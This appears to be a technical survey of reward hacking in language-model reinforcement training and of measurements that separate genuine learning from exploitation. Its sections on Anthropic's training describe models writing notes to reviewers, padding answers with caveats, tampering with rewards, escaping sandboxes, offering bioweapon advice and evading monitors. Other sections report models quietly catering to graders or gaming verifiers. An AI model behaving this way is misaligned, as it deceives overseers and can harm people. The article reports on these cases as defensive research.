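Models don't always hack when a loophole is open, as six of the eight models in Countdown-Code showed. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a longer struggle to produce hacking. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier supplied the true score. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

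Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned reward hacking very slowly or not at all across many variations of reinforcement fine-tuning, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' scores grew five times more slowly than the reward. This gap overstates the hacking, because part of it came from honest attempts with bugs that the faulty verifier missed.

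The group then trained four models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent, so only GPT-OSS had acquired a general tendency to use them.

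The difference between model families that EleutherAI suspects can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B hacked heavily in Countdown-Code after seeing a few examples. One exploit works on every puzzle in that environment, while EleutherAI's problems require many different ones, some of them hard to find. A policy that rarely finds a working exploit gets little reward for exploiting, and learning one kind may not help it with another. A slow start over a few hundred steps is also weak evidence about a much longer run.

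### Production training at Anthropic

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) includes an account of reward hacking in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model. Companies rarely publish what goes wrong in their own training runs. Anthropic published the post after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

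In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement fine-tuning. The signs of trouble it describes were in the model's outputs. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It had apparently learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the environments before resuming.

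Anthropic doesn't list a change in the reward curve among the signs. If the notes and disclaimers raised the reward, as the company's description suggests, they would have pushed the curve up and made the run look better. A person or program had to read the outputs to notice the problem, a habit that appeared where it made no sense. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also tended to hack, but Anthropic didn't detect this until late in training. Anthropic had since built automated monitoring of its environments.

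By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and put them back only after repairs.

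The figure of 10 percent counts environments with any kind of defect, so it is not an estimate of how many a model exploited. It may also be too low, since Anthropic says its checks miss some flawed environments. In some cases, monitors flagged a problem and human reviewers dismissed it as a false alarm. In a run that mixes many environments, exploitation would also be hard to see in the average reward. If it raised the reward from 0.5 to 1 in 2 percent of the tasks, the mean would rise by only 0.01.

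To find out what such environments do to a model, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-sized model on 80 of them from its real collection. Monitoring had caught a model hacking in some of them during actual training runs, and a quality review had found that the others could be hacked.

The resulting model had a strong drive to score highly, even when that required harmful actions. In simulated tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other computer systems. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making biological weapons when a grader appeared to reward it. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. A second language model simulated every tool in these tests, so no real system was at risk.

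Anthropic ran the simulated security tests on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. The comparison supports the company's conclusion that a large amount of reward hacking in training can make a model willing to do serious harm to complete a task. It doesn't show how much hacking that takes, because the 80 environments were chosen as the worst cases, whereas most environments in a normal run are sound. Training another copy of the model on repaired versions of the same 80 would separate the effect of the flaws from that of the additional training.

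## Whether rising reward shows new ability

A policy can earn more reward without exploiting anything or gaining a new ability. Suppose a verifier makes no mistakes and the share of accepted answers rises from 40 to 70 percent. The policy now solves more problems on its first attempt, but it may have learned either a new way to solve them or only to put its answers where the verifier reads them.

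### Four explanations for more correct answers

Rising reward can reflect format learning, where the policy could already find the right answer but wrote it in a form that the checker missed. It can also reflect recall, where the problems or their solutions were in the pretraining data, the text the model learned from before fine-tuning, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. A policy can also become more reliable, so that a solution it used to find on one attempt in five now turns up on most attempts. Finally, it may learn a new procedure, a way of solving problems that the starting model almost never produced.

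| Explanation | Training reward | Held-out accuracy | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format learning | Rises early, then stops | Rises with a strict checker, hardly with a lenient one | Starting model catches up at small k |
| Recall | Rises on problems from the pretraining data | Rises on old benchmarks but not on newly written problems | Starting model often finds the remembered answers within several attempts |
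| Greater reliability | Rises, then levels off | Rises on new problems of familiar kinds | Rises at k = 1, stays level or falls at large k |
| New procedures | Rises, sometimes after a plateau | Rises on problems that the starting model almost never solved | Rises even at large k |

The reward curve is a poor way to choose between these explanations because it tracks pass@1, which rises in all four cases. Suppose the starting model solves 60 of 100 problems on 20 percent of attempts and the other 40 on 0.1 percent. After training, one policy solves 45 of the 60 on 80 percent of attempts and never solves the other 15. Another keeps its old success rates on the 60 and solves the hard 40 on 60 percent of attempts. Both policies raise average pass@1 from about 12 percent to about 36 percent, though only the second improves on the hard problems.

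| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12% | 62% |
| More reliable policy | 36% | 47% |
| Policy with a new procedure | 36% | 100% |

Format can account for a large part of a gain. In the experiment with reversed rewards that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500. For the same model and benchmark before training, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 41.6 percent and *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 49.2. These differences must come from the prompt, the sampling settings and the way each team extracted and checked the answers. About 37 to 44 of the 67 points gained in the first experiment were therefore available without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat its starting model with a few worked examples in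 the prompt, since adding them requires no training.

### Training with random rewards

Shao and colleagues tested how much of the gain from training depends on correct rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times on the same problems, changing only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500. The table shows the gains after 300 steps.

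| Answers that earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

With random rewards, the reward curve was flat apart from noise while accuracy climbed by 21.4 points. Runs that gave the reward with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 all eventually gained 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, because every answer scored the same.

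The gains mostly disappeared with other model families. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. OLMo2 improved substantially only with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues therefore warn against testing a training method on a single family, which is especially important because nearly all studies in the field use Qwen models.

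A habit that the Qwen mathematics models already had explains part of the gain. Before reinforcement fine-tuning, the model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers and made up the output, because it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, and answers in plain language 28.0 percent. If every answer had used code at that accuracy, the score would have risen from 49.4 to 60.9 percent without any new skill. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. Averaged over the rewards tested, problems on which the model switched from plain language to code accounted for 58 percent of the gain.

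A prompt can bring out the same habit without training. When the researchers made the Qwen model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. The team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a meaningless prompt that improved the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

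Code is not the whole explanation. When the team gave the format reward only to answers without Python, its benefit disappeared, but the reward for wrong answers still worked on MATH-500 under the same restriction. (Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so matching them probably required mostly sound reasoning.)

The two runs ended with similar scores but probably got there in different ways. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first and then fell, as the model became more accurate in plain language. The 7.7-point difference between 29.1 and 21.4 is therefore not a good measure of how much mathematics the model learned from correct rewards.

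### Clipping, memory or a strong start

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must have had the ability already. Researchers disagree about what brings that ability out.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping explains why training on random rewards can improve a model. With random rewards, the expected advantage of every answer is zero, so without clipping the updates would have no preferred direction. Because clipping mainly restrains rare tokens, it could strengthen habits that the model already favours. To test this, the team removed clipping, either by switching it off or by making only one update per batch. Over 650 steps, the model trained with clipping improved and wrote more code. The runs without clipping did not reproduce this, although their results varied widely between seeds and some improved by chance.

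Chen and colleagues reject this explanation. They derived an upper bound on the effect of clipping under random rewards and concluded that it is too small to provide a useful learning signal. Consistent with this, they saw gains from random rewards even without clipping. They think the model's starting strength matters more. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards do it less harm. They also found gains in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Some of their models had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, which may be why Llama improved in their study but not in the earlier one.

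A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Wu and colleagues, who showed models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8 percent. On a benchmark of new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data was collected, also suggest contamination. The weak and random rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points on that exam, compared with gains of about 10 on the 2024 exam. But each exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

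Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, propose that the model had memorised many answers but wasn't using them, and that training switched it to retrieving them. This would explain why it got half of the answers wrong before training. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the Qwen model, while the full text of problem and answer became less so. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The team traced the retrieval to layers 18 to 20 of the network, where scaling certain neurons up or down raised or lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks.

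The evidence about retrieval is weaker than it looks because Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule also covers problems the model had learned to solve. Their results on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark without signs of leakage, suggest that more than memory is involved. Accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved with correct, incorrect and random rewards. The researchers attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

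Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ruled out memory of particular problems by generating new arithmetic problems. They compared two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused text. To separate the effects of the model and its answers, they recorded a fixed set of answers from each version, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both versions on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination.

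| Source of the answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining version | Pretraining version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining version | Mid-training version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training version | Pretraining version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training version | Mid-training version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training version gained more even when both versions learned from the same answers with the same rewards. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this by itself, because both versions had the same number of wrongly rewarded answers.

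A slightly later version of the model rose from 20.5 percent accuracy to as much as 68.5 percent after training on questions made of random tokens, as long as the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never exceeded 23 percent. This is consistent with the model already having the relevant skill and mainly needing training to use it when asked.

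The best runs in this study exaggerate the effect because they were picked from 16 or 32 runs by checking their answers against the correct ones. Even a positive mean gain is less surprising than it seems, because a model that starts at 13.5 percent can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so random changes to its behavior may raise the average.

The explanations are compatible. Memorization probably accounts for much of the gain on MATH-500 in Qwen models, but it can't explain gains on newly generated problems. Clipping may determine which habits grow in some runs without being necessary in all of them. A large rise in accuracy on an old benchmark may have little to do with the reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend also reporting a run with random or format-only rewards, which shows how much of the gain would have happened without rewarding correct answers.

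### Does the starting model catch up with more attempts?

Another test is to give the starting model many attempts at each problem. If it then solves as many problems as the trained policy, training has probably done little more than make existing solutions more frequent. Yue and colleagues made this comparison central to a debate in 2025 with a paper asking whether reinforcement learning takes a model's reasoning beyond its base model's. Later papers cite it for the view that training narrows the range of a model's answers, which improves results on single attempts but improves them little or not at all when the model gets many attempts.

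Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) make detailed comparisons of this kind in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*. They trained two models with GRPO on 1,000 competition problems, sampling 64 answers to each. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after training.

| Model and benchmark | pass@1 | pass@k at the largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2022–2024 | 6.3 → 7.6 | 43.3 → 47.8 (k = 256) |
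| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 39.5 → 46.7 | 87.0 → 86.0 (k = 128) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 45.1 → 54.2 | 97.0 → 97.5 (k = 32) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2022–2024 | 1.1 → 1.9 | 32.5 → 32.2 (k = 256) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 26.1 → 32.1 | 79.2 → 80.8 (k = 64) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 43.4 → 56.8 | 98.5 → 98.0 (k = 32) |

Most of the gains nearly vanish at large k, as would be expected if training made the models more reliable. The clearest exception is the Qwen model on AIME, but that gain depends on the seed. With two other seeds, GRPO reached a pass@256 of 43.3 and 44.4 percent, compared with 43.3 percent for the untrained model.

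Pass@k at large k can also credit a model for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time. A model whose wrong answers are more varied gets more of these lucky hits, which favours the starting model. The benchmarks can also leave too little room for a new procedure to raise the score. On GSM8K, the untrained models already solve at least 97 percent of the problems within 32 attempts. Finally, training on 1,000 problems is a short run, so these results are weak evidence about longer ones.

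Cao and colleagues' main experiment shows how much a reward curve can leave out. GRPO gives every correct answer to a problem the same advantage, so a common type of solution receives more total credit than a rare one. If four correct answers use one method, two use another and one uses a third, the methods get 57, 29 and 14 percent of the credit. Their variant, Cue-GRPO, groups correct answers by textual signs of their method, such as a square root or the phrase "Case 1", and gives more weight to answers from small groups. In the example above, the three methods would get 38, 33 and 29 percent before some final adjustments.

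With seed 7, Cue-GRPO had a pass@1 of 8.3 percent on AIME and GRPO had 8.4, so the two policies would look equally good on a curve of average reward on these problems. With 256 attempts per problem, however, Cue-GRPO solved 42 of the 90 problems (46.7 percent) and GRPO solved 39 (43.3 percent). Cue-GRPO also led with the other two seeds, by two and four problems. The evidence is still thin, because these gains depend on very rare successes. In the main pair of runs, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO never did, but only 12 of its more than 2,000 attempts at them were correct.

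In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that the usual methods cause this narrowing. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training updates strengthen or weaken together. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO are very likely to concentrate almost all of the probability on a single strategy per problem. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy improved for a time and then dropped abruptly. Such a run would look successful at first, even though the policy had already lost most of its alternative strategies.

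### Building new procedures from old steps

Nobody knows exactly what was in an ordinary language model's pretraining data, which makes it hard to call any solution new. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided the problem by creating the pretraining data themselves. They trained a small model on chains of simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right final result. A program could check every step the model wrote.

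After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. It first became more reliable at the individual steps it could already perform, then began to combine them, either by replacing several consecutive steps with one or by carrying out independent steps at the same time. The combined steps were valid, and the model reused them on other problems.

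Rejection fine-tuning is a useful comparison because it also learns from the model's own successes. It samples answers, keeps the right ones and trains the model to imitate them. It improved quickly at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did better because it was more selective, not because it explored more. New strategies also appeared only if pretraining had organised the single steps into procedures that reinforcement learning could later shorten.

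The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before GRPO, the model rarely found valid shortened solutions within 1,024 attempts; afterward, it found them within 16. For example, if "rarely" meant a pass@1024 of 10 percent and the trained model had a pass@16 of 90 percent, the chance of success per attempt on a single problem would have grown from about 0.0001 to 0.13, or more than a thousandfold. The shortened steps also worked with new variables and on a type of problem that training had never required.

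This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than repeat solutions the model already finds in a reasonable number of attempts. It also shows why the two sides of the debate can disagree about the same run. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the starting model gets each right 40 percent of the time, so it completes the whole solution on about one attempt in 10,000. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the model completes the solution on 35 percent of attempts. None of the steps is new, but the starting model would almost never have produced the whole solution. Since a language model gives nearly every text some probability, "new" has a clear meaning only relative to a stated number of attempts.

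These results may differ from those on AIME and MATH-500 because the tasks differ. Starting models already solve many competition problems within a few dozen attempts, so reliability is the easiest thing for training to improve. On the rewriting and circuit tasks, models had more to gain from combining steps. We can't infer from either setting how often a typical training run produces new procedures.

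### Rewards from majority voting

Some methods compute rewards without known correct answers. With majority voting, the policy answers a problem several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The reward curve then measures agreement. If five of eight answers agree, the mean reward is 0.625, whether those five are right or wrong.

Voting can raise accuracy by making the policy more reliable on problems where its most common answer is right. On other problems, it makes the most common wrong answer permanent. Suppose a policy answers problem A correctly 40 percent of the time, with its wrong answers widely scattered. On problem B, it is right 30 percent of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time. If training makes the policy always give its most common answer to each problem, agreement rises to 100 percent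 and average accuracy rises from 35 to 50 percent. Pass@8 falls from 96 to 50 percent because the policy can no longer solve problem B.

Ye and colleagues found this pattern when they trained models on unlabelled test problems using majority voting. On AIME 2024, the training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 4.4 to 15.6 percent but lowered its pass@16 from 30 to 20 percent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended at 6.67 percent on both measures. It solved two problems on all 16 attempts and the other 28 on none, whereas before training it had solved seven at least once. Gupta and Joshi cite a related study in which pass@1 stayed level or rose, although the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of the problems and gained it for only 0.7 percent.

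Early in training, rewards based on majority voting can be more accurate than the majority answers themselves. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92 percent of the rewards were. When a wrong majority is small, most other wrong answers differ from it and correctly earn no reward. As agreement grows, more answers match the wrong majority and are rewarded by mistake. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

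Training can end in complete collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that rollout accuracy in one of Ye and colleagues' majority-vote runs fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent while the training reward rose. Ye and colleagues found that collapsing policies gave fewer and fewer different final answers, until they gave the same one to entire batches of unrelated problems. Such a policy earns the maximum reward because all its answers to each problem match.

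The team traced the cause to the few tokens that state the final answer. KL divergence rose sharply on these tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning before them. Training remained stable when the researchers excluded the answer tokens from the update or gave them a quarter of the normal update. At half the normal update, accuracy declined gradually, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. Apparently, training made an answer more likely more easily than it improved the reasoning that leads to it.

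Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem, because a larger sample identifies the most common answer more reliably but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. In a version of the method that left out the answer tokens, raising the number of answers per problem from eight to 64 left the average score over several benchmarks at 34.4 percent and made each step take five times as long.

Rewards based on the policy's confidence have the same problem. In Ye and colleagues' longer runs, a policy trained to be certain of its answers ended up confidently repeating itself. Gupta and Joshi report that every self-generated reward in one large study eventually collapsed, by about step 1,000 even under the most stable settings. Stopping earlier can preserve the gains, but choosing when to stop requires problems with known answers. Ye and colleagues used such problems to pick the best checkpoint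 for the methods that collapsed, so those methods' published scores are better than a developer without known answers could expect.

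## Measurements that separate learning from exploitation

Developers can log several other quantities alongside the reward to find out why it is rising. Each can rule out some explanations but not others.

| Measurement | How to compute it | What it can exclude | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same grader | Mean reward on problems kept out of training | Memorised training answers | An exploit that works on any prompt raises this score too |
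| Independent grader | Accuracy of a random sample of answers under a different kind of check | Exploits that fool only the training grader | Both graders have the same weakness |
| Hidden tests | Share of accepted programs that pass tests the policy never sees | Programs fitted to the visible tests | The hidden tests are faulty, or the policy can alter the program that runs them |
| Separate reward components | Mean of each part of the reward, times its weight | Points for format or other extras as the source of the rise | The exploit is inside the correctness score |
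| Answer length | Reward among answers of similar length, and the share cut off at the limit | Longer answers as the source of the rise | The exploit leaves the length unchanged |
| KL divergence | Mean log ratio of the policy's to the starting model's probability for whole answers | A change in the policy as the cause, if the value is close to zero | A large value shows how far the policy moved, not whether it improved |
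| Entropy | Mean over token positions, with a count of different final answers | Lost variety as the cause of a plateau, if entropy is still high | It falls during both learning and exploitation |
| Early and late answers | Two checkpoints answer the same prompts, and a reader compares the answers without knowing which is which | A conspicuous new habit as the source of the rise | The exploit was there from the start or is hard to see |

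### Checking the answers again

Many teams use the training grader to score a policy's answers to new prompts. This detects memorising but not hacking. If a policy earns 0.80 on its training problems and 0.55 on new ones of the same kind, part of its gain is specific to the training set. If it earns 0.79 on the new ones, the grader may still be accepting wrong answers on both sets, as the verifier did in the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues.

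An independent grader gives an estimate of the true accuracy. Let P be the share of answers that the training grader accepts, q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and u the share of rejected answers that are right. Then

accuracy = P · (1 − q) + (1 − P) · u

Suppose that at step 100 the training grader accepts 50 percent of the answers, and a second check finds that 10 percent of the accepted answers are wrong and 10 percent of the rejected ones are right. Accuracy is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. At step 500, the grader accepts 80 percent of the answers, but 50 percent of the accepted answers are wrong and 5 percent of the rejected ones are right. Accuracy has fallen to 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41, although the reward has risen by 0.30.

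A few hundred answers are enough to find a common exploit but not a rare one. If 20 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, q is 10 percent, give or take 4 points. If none are wrong, q could still be as high as 1.5 percent. The sample should contain only one answer per prompt, because a grader that misjudges one answer to a problem often misjudges the others. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between such errors across eight rollouts on the same prompt. At that correlation, 200 answers from 25 prompts give about as much information as 42 independent ones.

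Adding more judge models helps less than their number suggests, because they make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judge models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. A different kind of grader, such as a program that runs the code or a subject expert, is more likely to catch what the training grader misses.

Disagreement between two graders doesn't prove exploitation either. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of a set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. A gap between two such checkers may therefore come only from how they handle notation. The answers on which graders disagree are still worth reading first, since another study in the survey found that most such answers were wrong.

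Hidden tests work best against answers that fit only the visible cases. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models list each example's class instead of stating the rule. Hidden tests would expose them because a list can't classify an example that isn't on it.

The hidden tests need checking too. Gupta and Joshi report that when a language model wrote additional tests to repair weak ones, 62 percent of its tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Hidden tests also have to run on a fresh copy of the task that the policy can't access, because a program that disables the test software may pass the hidden tests as easily as the visible ones.

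### Getting more out of the training logs

Logging each reward component separately takes little effort and can immediately show when most of a rise in reward comes from formatting. It also shows when one measure of quality changes without another. Wahi gives an example from prompt optimisation, where a program revises a model's instructions instead of its weights. One revision raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at its main task, identifying defects, didn't change.

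Comparing answers of similar length shows whether a rise in reward comes from answers getting longer. Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to 40 percent of short answers and 70 percent of long ones, and 0 to the rest, both early and late in the run. If the share of long answers grows from 20 to 80 percent, the mean reward rises from 0.46 to 0.64. The shift toward long answers accounts for the whole rise, since the mean reward within each group hasn't changed. The rise may still reflect real improvement, because longer answers can contain more of the necessary work. If the reward had instead risen equally among short and long answers, length could not explain it.

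The KL divergence between the policy and the starting model limits how much of a rise in reward can come from a change in the policy. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy at divergence d from the starting model can differ from it in expected reward by at most √(d/2). A rise from 0.45 to 0.75 therefore needs a divergence of at least 0.18. If the logged divergence is 0.02, the change in the policy accounts for at most 0.10 of the rise, and the rest must come from noise, easier prompts or a change in the grader. The limit applies to the divergence over whole answers, not the much smaller per-token average that some programs log.

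A large divergence is harder to interpret. A policy that puts all its probability on answers the starting model gave with probability p has a divergence of at least −ln p. This minimum is 3.0 for an exploit that began at 5 percent of answers and 6.9 for a correct method that began at 0.1 percent, so the policy that learned the difficult but correct method would look more suspicious. Wahi makes the general point that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit close to the starting model's behavior, while a large change may lead to answers that the grader scores correctly.

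Entropy is the worst measurement for separating learning from exploitation, because it falls in both cases. Averaging entropy over all tokens can also hide a fixed phrase. If a policy adds the same ten words to a 400-word answer, the average changes by only two or three percent.

Comparing answers from early and late in training takes more work, but it can reveal an exploit that nobody anticipated. The notes to "the reviewer" that led Anthropic to discard three days of training were a habit of this kind. Once a reader has noticed a new habit, removing it from a sample of late answers and rescoring them, with nothing else changed, shows whether it raises the reward. If deleting a closing sentence lowers the mean score from 0.85 to 0.60, the judge was rewarding that sentence. If the score stays at 0.85, the habit was probably a side effect of some other change.

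### Detectors on runs with known hacks

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models can do this comparison automatically. They used the six CHERRL runs in which a policy had learned to exploit a bonus the researchers had planted. Text-matching rules defined when hacking began in each run. The detectors did not see these rules, the clean reward or the bonus.

The team's detector is an agent that can open answers from any training step, count words and patterns, run Python code and keep a list of hypotheses. It typically compares the beginning and end of a run, proposes an exploit, measures how common it is and then narrows down the step where it took hold. The team also gave the same files to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on several different models. Two simpler monitors, one of which also saw the reward, read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps,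 including the policy's written reasoning, and judged each step separately.

| Detector | Runs missed | Total error in onset (steps) | Total distance outside the onset range (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | 11 |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 0 | 269 | 86 |
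| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 0 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 0 | 420 | 329 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) |
| Step-by-step monitor that sees the reward | 3 | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) |

Both step-by-step monitors missed the hacking in all three runs on medical questions. A warm closing phrase in one medical answer looks harmless, and it becomes suspicious only when most answers late in training have it and few early ones do. Access to the reward didn't help, and the monitor that had it was less accurate on the runs where both detected hacking. A good answer and a successful hack are both expected to score high.

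The evidence for comparing checkpoints is stronger than the evidence for this particular agent. When both used Qwen3.5-plus, the agent's total error was 78 steps smaller than Claude Code's, entirely because of the run with the word "empower". The agent was off by 16 steps in that run and Claude Code by 104. Over the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly closer. Haiku's poor total also comes mostly from one run, where it put the onset at step 158 instead of 460.

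Besides reading only one step at a time, the simple monitors were limited to 48 answers per run, while the agents had no such limit. In a run of 500 steps, the monitors' checkpoints would be about 33 steps apart, which limits how precisely they can date events in the run.

A detector can also time an exploit correctly but misidentify its cause. Claude Code with Haiku timed the exploit in the "empower" run to within 34 steps but described it as "length optimization". A team that acted on this diagnosis would have penalised long answers and left the flaw in place.

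All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. A detector that always reported hacking would also have missed none. The two CHERRL settings in which the policy never exploited the bonus would be a natural test. The agents also worked on completed runs, so they could compare early answers with fully developed exploits that wouldn't exist yet during a live run.

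### How much reasoning the answer needed

A policy can write plausible reasoning and still get its reward from a shortcut. Xinpeng Wang, Nitish Joshi and colleagues propose a test for this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* They cut off the policy's written reasoning at several points, make it answer immediately and record how often the answer earns reward. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the problem, so a cheating policy should earn reward even when its reasoning is cut off early.

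Suppose two policies are made to answer after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of their reasoning. A policy that solves the problems honestly might have 0, 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent of its answers accepted, an average of 38 percent. A policy that copies a leaked answer might have 80, 85, 90, 90 and 90 percent accepted, an average of 87 percent. Both earn the same reward with their full reasoning, so the reward curve wouldn't distinguish them.

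The test would miss exploits that take as much reasoning as honest work. The policies of Tiwari and colleagues that learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions might pass it. A policy that does the task properly and adds a sentence of self-praise might also pass, because its answer still depends on the reasoning. Wang and colleagues, the CHERRL team, classify the test as a method for tasks with verifiable answers, which excludes most of the habits they studied. False alarms are likely on easy or memorised problems, where a policy can answer early without exploiting the grader.

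Reasoning can also have little effect on the answer in a run without reward hacking. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures how much the reasoning tokens affect the final answer and whether a verifier could reach a clear answer from the reasoning alone. Training Qwen2.5 models on automatically checked puzzles raised their accuracy but didn't reliably raise either measure. A low value is therefore a reason to inspect the answers, but it doesn't prove hacking. The change in a measure since the start of training, on the same problems, is more informative than its level.

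### Looking for the grader in the activations

Written reasoning also leaves things out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of OpenAI's o3 on tasks designed to reveal an interest in the grader. The reasoning mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases, but the final actions catered to it in 39 to 42 percent, so at least some of these actions came without any mention of the grader.

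A model's activations may contain information that its text omits. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, a classifier that computes w · h + b, where h is the list of activations at some point in the network and w and b are fitted to labelled examples. A high result means the model is probably representing the concept the probe was trained to detect.

Højmark and colleagues summarize what Anthropic found with such methods while training two Claude models. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes showed that the model represented easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and the difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation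 of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

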